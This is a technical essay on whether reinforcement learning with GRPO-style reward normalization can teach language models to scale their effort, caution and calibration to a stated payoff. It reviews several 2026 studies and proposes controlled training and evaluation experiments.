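A KL penalty can also create a tradeoff with the payoff if the code subtracts it from the reward, because the best success rate then depends on the payoff's size. GRPO usually puts the penalty in the loss instead, where it doesn't have this effect because dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards has already removed the payoff's size.

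### Whether the effort comparison survives the division

Per-prompt normalization removes the payoff's size, but it can preserve the comparison between effort levels, because the payoff and the cost of effort are the same for all answers to one prompt. For example, suppose the policy chooses between 2 and 7 units of effort and starts by picking each half the time. In very large groups, the numbers are as follows.

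| | Payoff of 1 | Payoff of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Average net reward with effort 2 | 0.66 | 86.3 |
| Average net reward with effort 7 | 0.30 | 99.2 |
| Standard deviation of the rewards | 0.30 | 25.1 |
| Average advantage of effort 7 | −0.60 | +0.26 |

The division changes the size of the advantages but not their signs, so training makes high effort less likely when the prompt offers 1 point and more likely when it offers 100, even though the update for 100 points is smaller.

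The comparison can fail in groups of ordinary size. With a payoff of 100, 57 percent of groups of eight contain only successes. The answers in such a group differ only in their cost, and the division scales that small difference up to full strength, as it did with the side signal in groups where every attempt failed. These groups push the policy toward low effort. Groups that contain a failure push it toward high effort, but there are too few of them to compensate. The average advantage of effort 7 is about −0.37 in groups of eight and −0.11 in groups of 16. It becomes positive only in larger groups, reaching 0.13 in groups of 32.

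With groups of eight, the policy would therefore learn low effort for both payoffs, although high effort is clearly better when the payoff is 100 points. Raising the payoff to 1,000 would hardly change this, because the payoff already outweighs the cost in every group with a failure and has no influence in groups without one.

Mean-centering without dividing by the standard deviation avoids the problem. In groups of eight, it gives effort 7 an average advantage of −0.16 for a payoff of 1 and +5.7 for a payoff of 100, and the signs are the same at every group size. An engineer who needs the division can use larger groups or harder prompts, so that fewer groups consist entirely of successes.

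### Better at well-paid tasks without a response to payoff

A policy can do better on highly rewarded tasks without responding to payoff. In the bare setup, task B trains 100 times as strongly as task A, so after a run of limited length the policy is more skilled at B. Telling this policy that a problem from task A is worth 100 points would not help it, because it lacks practice at A.

Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Every Question Has Its Own Value*, allocated skill in this way on purpose. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on 100,000 exam questions, mostly in Chinese. A correct answer earned

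1 + min(10v, 1)

where v is the question's share of the exam's total points. A question worth 2 percent of an exam thus paid 1.2, and any question worth 10 percent or more paid 2. The points entered the reward, and nothing in their description of the method puts them in the prompt.

They compared this with a reward of 1 for every correct answer, using three training algorithms and both model sizes. Accuracy rose by an average of 2.4 percentage points on the fifth of questions with the highest value, and by just under 1 percentage point on the fifth with the lowest. The smaller model earned 57.9 percent of all available points, up from 55.9 percent, and the larger one earned 62.3 percent, up from 59.5 percent.

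The models also wrote much shorter answers, averaging 91 tokens instead of 202 for the smaller model. They stopped earlier on low-value questions and tended to continue longer on high-value ones. Yu and colleagues call this a value-sensitive policy for ending answers and attribute it to stronger updates on the token that ends an answer. In their formula, this update is the question's reward factor times a term that is positive when stopping is more likely to lead to a correct answer than continuing. The factor makes the update larger but never changes its sign, and the reward doesn't penalize length, so the best length of an answer doesn't depend on the question's value. If the policy treats valuable questions differently, it is probably responding to features that correlate with value. For example, high-value questions were harder, with a baseline accuracy of 54 to 61 percent compared with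 69 to 77 percent for low-value ones.

Two control runs raise doubts about how much of the effect comes from value. They used the smaller model and RLOO.

| Reward for a correct answer | Share of points earned | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56.7% | 186 tokens |
| 1.2 for every question | 55.1% | 358 tokens |
| Values shuffled among the questions | 57.4% | 281 tokens |
| The question's own value | 58.9% | 86 tokens |

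Multiplying every reward by 1.2 should barely affect training, especially with an optimizer like Adam. But the second run scored 1.6 points lower than the first, and its answers were almost twice as long. Such large differences between nearly identical runs suggest that much of the variation in the table, particularly in length, is chance. The 2.2-point gain from the questions' own values is only a little larger than the 1.6-point difference between these two runs.

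The GRPO runs support the same conclusion. The reward factor is the same for all answers to a question, so it cancels when GRPO does its usual division by the standard deviation of those answers' rewards. The smaller model still improved from 56.0 to 57.7 percent with GRPO, so either those runs left out the division or the gain had another cause.

Larger updates also don't guarantee more skill. When Wu and colleagues trained on four kinds of tasks at once, programming had the largest gradients throughout but was among the tasks that improved least. Arithmetic showed much the same pattern in their other runs.

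### Risk and the size of the stakes

Training on average reward gives a policy no incentive to become more cautious when the stakes are high. If a policy can take a sure 1 point or a 40 percent chance of 3, the gamble is better because it averages 1.2, and it stays better if both payoffs are multiplied by 100. Such a policy is risk-neutral, meaning that it ranks options only by their average reward.

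GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the group's rewards can make the policy choose the wrong option even when its input includes the prize. In groups of two, only the sign of the difference between the rewards matters. The sure answer beats the gamble 60 percent of the time, so GRPO trains the policy to take the sure point. In very large groups, the objective that Vojnovic and Yun derive favors the gamble. The table gives the gamble's average advantage for a policy that initially chooses each option half the time.

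| Group size | Average advantage of the gamble |
|---|---|
| 2 | −0.10 |
| 4 | −0.09 |
| 8 | 0.00 |
| Very large | +0.10 |

In groups of eight, the two effects almost exactly cancel at the start, and whichever option becomes more common then tends to take over. The gamble does worst when it is rare. If a group contains one gamble and seven sure answers, the gamble gets an advantage of +2.65 when it wins and −2.65 when it loses, whatever the size of the prize. It wins only 40 percent of the time, so its average advantage is −0.53. To learn from the size of the prize, the policy needs groups that contain several gambles, or a version of GRPO that only subtracts the mean, which favors the gamble at every group size.

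### Why larger groups don't fix forecasts

Larger groups help with gambles because each attempt's outcome is drawn separately, so a group contains both wins and losses. But when a model forecasts an event, all answers in a group are scored against the same outcome. *ALPHABET* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that GRPO's division then distorts the forecasts even in very large groups.

The researchers trained a language model to search for news and report a probability for each possible outcome of an event. The reward was a proper scoring rule, under which a forecaster gets its best average score by reporting its true beliefs. One such rule is the Brier score, the sum of squared differences between the reported probabilities and what happened, where lower is better. Proper scoring works because a confident miss lowers the reward much more than a confident hit raises it. The relative size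 of rewards across outcomes gives the forecaster a reason to report honestly.

The division weakens this. Ye and colleagues prove that training with it pushes the policy toward probabilities proportional to q/σ instead of q, where q is an outcome's probability and σ is the spread of the scores that the policy's various reports would receive if that outcome occurred.

For example, suppose an event has an 80 percent chance and the model's reports vary slightly around 80 percent. With the Brier score, the reports' scores vary four times as much if the event doesn't happen as if it does. Dividing each outcome's probability by its relative spread gives weights of 0.8/1 and 0.2/4, or 0.8 and 0.05, so training pushes the reports toward 0.8/0.85, which is 94 percent. Once they get there, the same calculation gives a target of 98 percent. The model becomes increasingly overconfident, although with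 more than two outcomes it can also become underconfident.

They trained GLM-4.5-Air, a 106-billion-parameter model, on 1,028 events from the prediction market Polymarket, with and without the division. The division made the model's probabilities steadily worse during training, whether the reward was the Brier score or a logarithmic score. The forecasts became too extreme, but the model still ranked the correct outcome first about as often. Without the division, their best model improved the Brier score from 0.731 to 0.626 and accuracy from 41.6 to 50.5 percent.

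An engineer who looked only at accuracy would have missed the damage. The same could happen whenever a policy must weigh a rare large loss against frequent small gains and all answers in a group share the same random outcome.

### A model that learned to follow stated effort

Kleinman and colleagues provide the clearest experiment on whether a number in the prompt can come to control a model's effort. They started from Qwen models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters that had learned to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, and trained them on about 40,000 mathematics problems. For each problem, the method works as follows:

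1. The code draws an effort level r between 20 and 100 percent at random and adds a sentence such as "Let's spend 50% effort" to the prompt.
2. The model writes 16 answers.
3. The code takes the average length of the correct answers and multiplies it by 2.5.
4. A correct answer earns 1 if it is shorter than r times this number. Every other answer earns 0.

If correct answers average 2,000 tokens, the limit is 1,000 tokens at 20 percent effort and 5,000 at full effort. Because the limit depends on the problem and on the model's current answers, hard problems get higher limits than easy ones, and the limit falls as the model learns to be brief.

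This design meets all three conditions. The model receives the effort level as input, and the level is drawn at random, so it can't be predicted from the problem. The best length depends on the level. All 16 answers share the same level, and each earns either the full reward or nothing, so GRPO's division has no small differences to amplify. Kleinman and colleagues could therefore use GRPO unchanged.

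At the start of training, the stated effort level made almost no difference to the length or accuracy of the answers, so the models had to learn to respond to it. After 1,000 updates, higher levels generally produced longer and more accurate answers. Answers became shorter at every level during training, while accuracy improved at levels of 70 percent and above. On mathematics, the trained models matched their original accuracy with 1.9 to 3.7 times fewer tokens. On one easy problem, a model answered correctly in 224 tokens at 50 percent effort and in 1,183 at full effort.

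The model's response to the effort level carried over to subjects outside the training data more reliably than its accuracy did. On questions from the LSAT (law school admission), GPQA Diamond (science) and MMLU (general knowledge), a higher effort level again generally brought longer answers and higher accuracy. The trained model beat the original on the LSAT but scored lower on the other two tests while using far fewer tokens.

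### From stated effort to stated points

In a further experiment, Kleinman and colleagues replaced the effort level with points. The prompt told a 1.5-billion-parameter model that a correct answer would earn between 1 and 5 points, and the code converted the points into a length limit equivalent to effort levels from 48 to 80 percent. The model again learned to write longer and more accurate answers for more points. But a correct answer within the limit always earned a reward of 1, so the number of points only indicated the permitted length.

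They also tried a reward without a length limit. With p for the stated points and T for the number of tokens, a correct answer earned

1 − (λ/p) · T

and a wrong answer lost the same amount for its length but didn't get the 1. This looks like a length penalty, but multiplying it by p gives p − λT, which is a payoff of p points minus a fixed price λ for each token. Per-prompt normalization cancels the factor p, so both versions train the model identically. The experiment is therefore a real test of stated payoffs, with the same trade-off as in the effort calculation.

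| Price per token | Cost of 1,000 tokens | Response to the stated points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.1 points | None |
| 0.001 | 1 point | More tokens and higher accuracy for more points, within a narrow range |

With the lower token penalty, the model became more accurate and used fewer tokens than before training, but the changes were the same for 1 point as for 5. With the higher penalty, it did respond to the number of points, but its answers averaged under 2,000 tokens on every test and were much less accurate. Kleinman and colleagues conclude that this kind of reward is very sensitive to the size of the token penalty.

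Dividing by the spread may explain why the lower per-token penalty failed. When all 16 answers to a problem are correct, they differ only in length, and the division cancels λ/p, so the pressure to be brief is the same whether the problem is worth 1 point or 5. When some answers are wrong, 1,000 extra tokens reduce the reward by only 2 to 10 percent of the reward for a correct answer, so correctness dominates whatever the points. With the higher penalty, the reduction is 20 to 100 percent, and the number of points makes a real difference. Nobody has tested this explanation. One test would be to repeat the run with the lower penalty, subtracting the mean but not dividing by the spread, so that the points affect every group.

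### Why stated effort is not quite a payoff

A stated effort level limits how long an answer may be, whereas a stated payoff leaves the policy to choose the length by weighing the points against the penalty for more work. In the effort calculation, making the penalty per unit of effort ten times as large lowers the best effort for 100 points from 6.9 to 4.6, but it would not change the meaning of "50% effort".

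With e1, the user decides how much effort an answer is worth. Kleinman and colleagues set a price on time for three sets of mathematics problems, based on how many minutes a student would get for each. The best number of tokens differed widely between the sets, but at any given price the best effort level was similar. Someone who knows what an answer is worth can therefore choose a level that should suit both easy and hard problems. The model has learned to turn the level into an amount of reasoning, but not to choose the level from the payoff.

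The run with the higher per-token penalty comes closer, because the model had to find the right length for each payoff by itself. But its payoffs covered only a small range. In the effort calculation, going from 1 to 5 points raises the best effort from 2.3 to 3.9, and 100 points would raise it to 6.9. A policy trained only on payoffs of 1 to 5 points might extend the pattern to 100, treat 100 like 5, or ignore it, and it would get the same training reward in all three cases.

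## Test the trained policy for a response to payoff size

A training setup that could have taught a model to respond to payoff size may not have done so, and a model can also learn to respond to stakes from other sources. The direct test is to change the payoff stated in a prompt and see whether the model behaves differently.

### Change only the number

The test needs problems on which extra work helps, and one sentence that states what a correct answer is worth.

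1. Write each problem in five versions, offering 1, 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 points for a correct answer. Keep everything else the same, including who receives the points.
2. Run every version in its own session and sample many answers. On problems the model solves half the time, 5,000 independent answers per payoff give a standard error of 1 percentage point for the difference in accuracy between two payoffs.
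3. Count the tokens in each answer, including any reasoning, and score its accuracy.
4. Measure risk-taking separately. Offer a choice between a sure amount and a coin flip, and find the sure amount at which the model switches, known as its certainty equivalent. Then multiply all the amounts by 10, 100 and so on, and repeat.
5. As a positive control, replace the payoff with a direct instruction to work as hard as possible. If tokens and accuracy don't change then either, a flat response to payoff is uninformative.
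6. As a second control, put the same numbers where they don't affect the reward, as in "This is problem 10,000." If the model writes more after that sentence too, it is responding to large numbers rather than to payoffs.

In the earlier effort calculation, each tenfold increase in payoff adds 2.3 units of effort, so effort rises linearly with the logarithm of the payoff. Accuracy rises from 90 to 99 to 99.9 percent, which leaves almost no room for further increases. A test that measured only accuracy could miss a response that is obvious in the token counts.

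*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) shows why the positive control matters. Moon prompted 12 checkpoints of small open models with a payoff of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and t for abstaining. Adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20 to 91 percent at t = 0.75. With that line in place, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the rate by 0.8 percentage points, although a higher payoff for abstaining should have raised it. Someone who saw only the 91 percent might conclude that the models were weighing the payoffs.

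The models might have failed because they couldn't accurately estimate their chances of being right. To check this, Moon supplied the probability that a proposed answer was correct and had the models either give that answer or abstain. They scored 0.037 on a scale where 0 means ignoring t and 1 means following the rule exactly.

### Absolute size or rank

A model that works harder for 100 points than for 1 may be responding to the size of the payoff or only to its rank among the payoffs it has seen. To distinguish the two, each prompt below lists the payoffs of three problems but asks the model to solve only the one worth 100. The other payoffs vary between prompts.

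| Payoffs listed | Rank of 100 | Effort if size matters | Effort if rank matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 10, 100 | Highest | 6.9 | High |
| 10, 100, 1,000 | Middle | 6.9 | Medium |
| 100, 1,000, 10,000 | Lowest | 6.9 | Low |

The test must not make the model split its effort among the listed problems. In the earlier example of a shared budget, the 100-point question got 5.3 of the 6 units when the other question was worth 1 point, but it would get only 0.7 if the other were worth 10,000. Under such a budget, a policy that weighed payoff sizes perfectly would look as if it followed their rank.

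Payoffs of 1, 99 and 100 provide a further check. If the policy responds to size, it puts almost as much effort into 99 as into 100, and if it responds to rank, its effort for 99 falls between its effort for 1 and for 100.

Listing several amounts together can change behavior. *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) gave models a choice between a coin flip for 20 tokens (game points) and a sure amount between 5 and 15. Claude Opus 5's certainty equivalent differed by about 1.5 tokens depending on whether it saw all the sure amounts at once or one at a time. Three other frontier models showed no difference. The test should therefore also include prompts that show 100 alone.

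Even then, the policy may be responding to how a payoff of 100 ranks among those it saw in training. To check, an engineer can train one copy on payoffs from 1 to 100 and another on payoffs from 100 to 10,000. If both copies put the same effort into earning 100 points, they are responding to the payoff's size rather than its rank.

### Preferred outcomes did not improve writing

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models write better when success would bring about an outcome they rank highly. They used seven models, among them DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5, and worked in three steps:

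1. Each model chose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving 1,000 people of one religion or 60 people from one country. Outcomes came from four domains (religions, animal species, countries and political policies), and each pair came from a single domain. A statistical model turned the choices into a ranking, which predicted held-out choices with 94.4 percent accuracy on average.
2. The model then wrote two versions of the same piece for a competition. One prompt promised that a winning entry would bring about an outcome from the top third of the model's own ranking, and the other promised one from the bottom third. The pieces were essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical incidents and translations from Chinese.
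3. Three other language models compared the two pieces without seeing what was at stake.

This gave 8,400 comparisons. The judges called more than half of them ties, and Zhou and Ackerman left those out of the win rates. They also ran several controls on the same tasks.

| What differed between the prompts | Win rate of the first version |
|---|---|
| High-ranked or low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Direct exhortation to do well, or none | 76.8% |
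| "World-class" or "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome or no outcome | 40.5% |

The 95 percent confidence interval for the first row runs from 48.7 to 53.6 percent, which includes chance and excludes a large average effect. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable gain. Exhortation produced a reliable gain in 25 of the 28, with win rates of 84.0 percent for essays and 61.8 percent for translations.

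The models could have done better work, so a ceiling doesn't explain the null result. They also took into account the outcome described in the prompt, since their writing got worse when the outcome was harmful. In the first step, they almost always chose to save more members of a group rather than fewer, so they distinguished the sizes of the outcomes when choosing, but size had no measurable effect on their writing.

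Larger differences in ranking did not produce larger gains. The prospect of saving 1,000 lives did not lead to better work than a competition with nothing at stake. The main runs had reasoning switched off, but repeating the essay task with reasoning on gave the same result. Tests on mathematics, programming and science questions also found no reliable advantage.

The study has two weaknesses as a test of payoff size. The high and low outcomes often differed in who would benefit as well as how many, and the largest number was only 1,000 times the smallest. A cleaner test would keep who benefits the same and change only the number.

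### Money, losses and larger gambles

Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026), in *Motivation in Large Language Models*, added short motivating or discouraging sentences to a wide range of tasks for five older models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B. Promising a $1,000 reward for completing a task raised the models' reported motivation and made them choose that task more often, but its effect on their work varied by model. In every model except Llama, threatening a loss of money affected performance and effort more than promising a gain did. The threat also consistently led to longer answers. Telling the models that their effort was pointless reliably made their answers shorter and worse.

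This experiment shows that effort can respond to a financial framing. But it compared the $1,000 reward with no reward, rather than with $10 or $100,000, so it cannot show whether the amount matters. Reported motivation is also a poor substitute for measuring effort, since the promised reward raised it without reliably improving the work.

Mikaelson and colleagues did vary the amount. They offered a choice between a sure sum and a coin flip that paid either 50% or 150% of its average value, and they raised that average from $10 to $10 million. The table shows how far the certainty equivalent fell below the average.

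| Model | At $10 | At $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B and Llama 4 Maverick | About 0% | Within 4% of zero |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | About 0% | About 8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 | About 5% | About 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10% | 24% |

So at the highest stakes, Claude Sonnet 5 would accept about $7.6 million instead of a coin flip worth $10 million on average. At least in hypothetical choices, the model responds to the stated size of a payoff over six orders of magnitude. The range of amounts in each prompt grew with the stakes, so changes in an amount's rank within its prompt can't explain the trend.

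In a separate experiment, the final number of game tokens determined how much computing hardware an AI would receive, how strongly its future answers would be steered toward helpfulness, or how much money a person would get. Eight of the nine models, all but GPT-5.6 Sol, changed their choices in at least one case, and 18 of the 20 statistically reliable changes were toward caution. The experiment compared prompts with a consequence to prompts without one, so it shows that stakes can affect choices, but not how the effect depends on their size.

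Who received the payoff mattered too. When its choices had no consequences, Kimi K3 accepted a sure amount 1.82 tokens smaller in place of a gamble worth 10 tokens on average when choosing for a person than when choosing for itself. A test that changes both the recipient and the payoff size could therefore show a difference that size did not cause.

### Why prompts alone cannot identify the cause

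Reinforcement learning on average reward probably didn't cause the growing caution, because it doesn't favor caution at high stakes. Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that the models may have copied the caution from human text, since people also become more risk-averse as real stakes rise. They also consider that later training may have taught it, and leave the question open.

*Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions* (2026) raises the same problem with the St. Petersburg game, in which a prize doubles with every tails until a coin lands heads. The average prize is infinite, but most of the 28 models tested offered only a small sum to play. A model could answer this way simply because people usually give small numbers when asked similar questions.

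A flat response is just as hard to trace to a cause. Training may have lacked one or more of the three conditions for learning payoff sensitivity, or a later stage may have erased a response the policy learned earlier, and the test result would look the same in each case.

If a checkpoint from before reinforcement learning already responds to payoff size, reinforcement learning did not create the response. A difference between the checkpoints before and after is harder to interpret, because successive training stages usually differ in their data, rewards and algorithms all at once. For this reason, Moon compared checkpoints from three stages of training but treats the differences between them as observational.

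### An experiment that could separate the causes

To find the cause, an engineer can train copies of one model that differ in a single setting. Every training prompt states a payoff drawn at random from 1, 3, 10, 30 and 100 points, and a correct answer earns that payoff. In half of the runs, every 1,000 tokens reduce the reward by 0.1 points. Each run subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides the result by one of three numbers. The table shows the predicted response to the stated payoff at the end of training.

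| Divisor | No effort cost | Effort cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | None, after a temporary lead for high payoffs | About 2,300 more tokens for each tenfold increase in payoff |
| One standard deviation for the batch | The same | The same |
| The prompt's own standard deviation | None at any point | Little or none in groups of eight if most answers are correct, and a clearer one in much larger groups |

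The token figures assume the same relationship between effort and success as the earlier calculation, so for real problems the direction of each prediction is more reliable than its size. The bottom right cell is the hardest to predict because it depends on how often groups contain both successes and failures.

Three additions would make the results easier to interpret. One copy should train on prompts with random payoffs but a fixed reward of 1 point for each correct answer, which shows the effect of exposure to the numbers alone. The original model should take the same tests, to measure any response to payoff size it had before training. Each cell also needs several random seeds, because nearly identical runs can differ by more than the effect under study.

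The runs should also leave out the KL penalty and entropy bonus, since either can make payoff size matter even without an effort cost. For example, a formula in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) implies that a model that starts out answering 88 percent of questions, trained with a KL coefficient of β = 0.1, will favor abstaining only where answering loses more than 0.2 points on average. Multiplying the rewards by 100 would lower that threshold to 0.002 in the original units.

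### Part of the experiment already exists

In *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, He, He and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison with abstention in place of effort. Each prompt stated a confidence target p. A correct answer earned 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −p/(1 − p). The penalty for a wrong answer was therefore 1 at a target of 0.5 and 9 at 0.9, and answering had a higher expected reward than abstaining only if the chance of being right was above p.

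An earlier attempt, *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025), stated the penalty in the prompt and trained with the same rewards, but the model abstained about equally often whatever the penalty was. It used GRPO, and He and colleagues attribute the failure to GRPO's division by the standard deviation. Suppose a group contains four wrong answers and four abstentions. After the division, the wrong answers get −1 and the abstentions +1 at every target. With mean-centering only, a wrong answer gets −0.06 at a target of 0.1 and −4.5 at a target of 0.9. After the division, only groups containing all three of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions still reflect the size of the penalty, and such groups were rare.

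He et al. tested this on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. They also multiplied all the rewards for a prompt by (1 − p)^b, which leaves the best decision unchanged but shrinks the rewards at high targets. The table shows whether abstention rates at targets of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 separated during training.

| Treatment | Did the rates separate? |
|---|---|
| Division, with b = 0 or with b rising from 0 to 1 | No |
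| Mean-centering only, b = 0 | Yes, early but with sharp fluctuations |
| Mean-centering only, b = 0.5 | Yes, but only late in training |
| Mean-centering only, b = 1 | Hardly |
| Mean-centering only, b rising from 0 to 1 | Yes, and they stayed apart |

With the last treatment, the abstention rate on eight benchmarks rose from about 19 percent at a target of 0.1 to 49 percent at 0.9. Accuracy on the questions the model answered rose from 68 to 81 percent. Doubling the group size to 16 did not fix the version with the division.

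According to He and colleagues, *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) argued that a single model lacks the capacity to adapt to every penalty. The result also weakens this explanation, because one small model learned to adjust once the division was removed.

At b = 1, a correct answer earns 1 − p and a mistake loses p, so abstaining is still the better choice exactly when confidence is below p. The failure at this setting matters for the proposed experiment because it shows that removing the division wasn't enough by itself. The large penalties at high targets also had to produce large updates, at least within the length of these runs.

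The effort experiment could test this by training one more copy with mean-centering only and every reward divided by the stated payoff. The best effort at each payoff would stay the same, but high payoffs would no longer produce larger updates. In the earlier example with groups of eight, the average advantage of high effort at a payoff of 100 would fall from +5.7 to +0.057. The advantage would still be positive, but the policy might learn to respond to payoff size too slowly for the experiment to detect it.

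He and colleagues ran each setting only once and did not vary the penalty for effort. They also told the model in the prompt to answer only if it was at least p confident, so it may have learned to follow that instruction rather than to weigh a payoff, much as e1 learned to follow a stated effort level. Kleinman and colleagues combined stated points with a per-token penalty, but only under per-prompt normalization. Neither study tested an effort penalty with mean-centering only, the combination with the clearest predicted response.

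### Payoffs outside the training range

If the policy was trained on payoffs of 1 to 100 points, the test should include payoffs of 1,000 and 10,000. A policy that has learned the general rule will keep adding about 2,300 tokens each time the payoff grows tenfold. If it has learned only to treat 100 as the maximum, its token use will stop rising above that payoff.

Evidence from related tasks is mixed. He and colleagues trained a model on targets up to 0.90, and its trend continued smoothly up to 0.95, but that increase only raises the penalty from 9 to 19. Moon trained a 7-billion-parameter model on decisions at two thresholds, and the model did not follow new thresholds consistently. A version trained on four thresholds answered less often as the threshold rose, but it failed a test that Moon had specified in advance, mainly because its decisions didn't match the training rule closely enough.

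In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to avoid risk in low-stakes gambles, then tested it with astronomically high stakes. The model chose the safe option 2 percent of the time before training, around 70 percent after supervised training on examples, and 52 percent after training on preferences between pairs of answers. The learned caution carried over at least partly across 98 orders of magnitude. Neither training method uses GRPO's reward normalization, so the result shows that a response to stakes can generalize widely, but it doesn't show that reinforcement learning would produce one.

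The token limit can also make the policy's response to payoff size appear to level off. In the proposed experiment, a payoff of 100 justifies about 6,900 tokens and a payoff of 10,000 justifies about 11,500. If the limit is 8,000 tokens, the curve will flatten even for a policy that has learned the rule perfectly.
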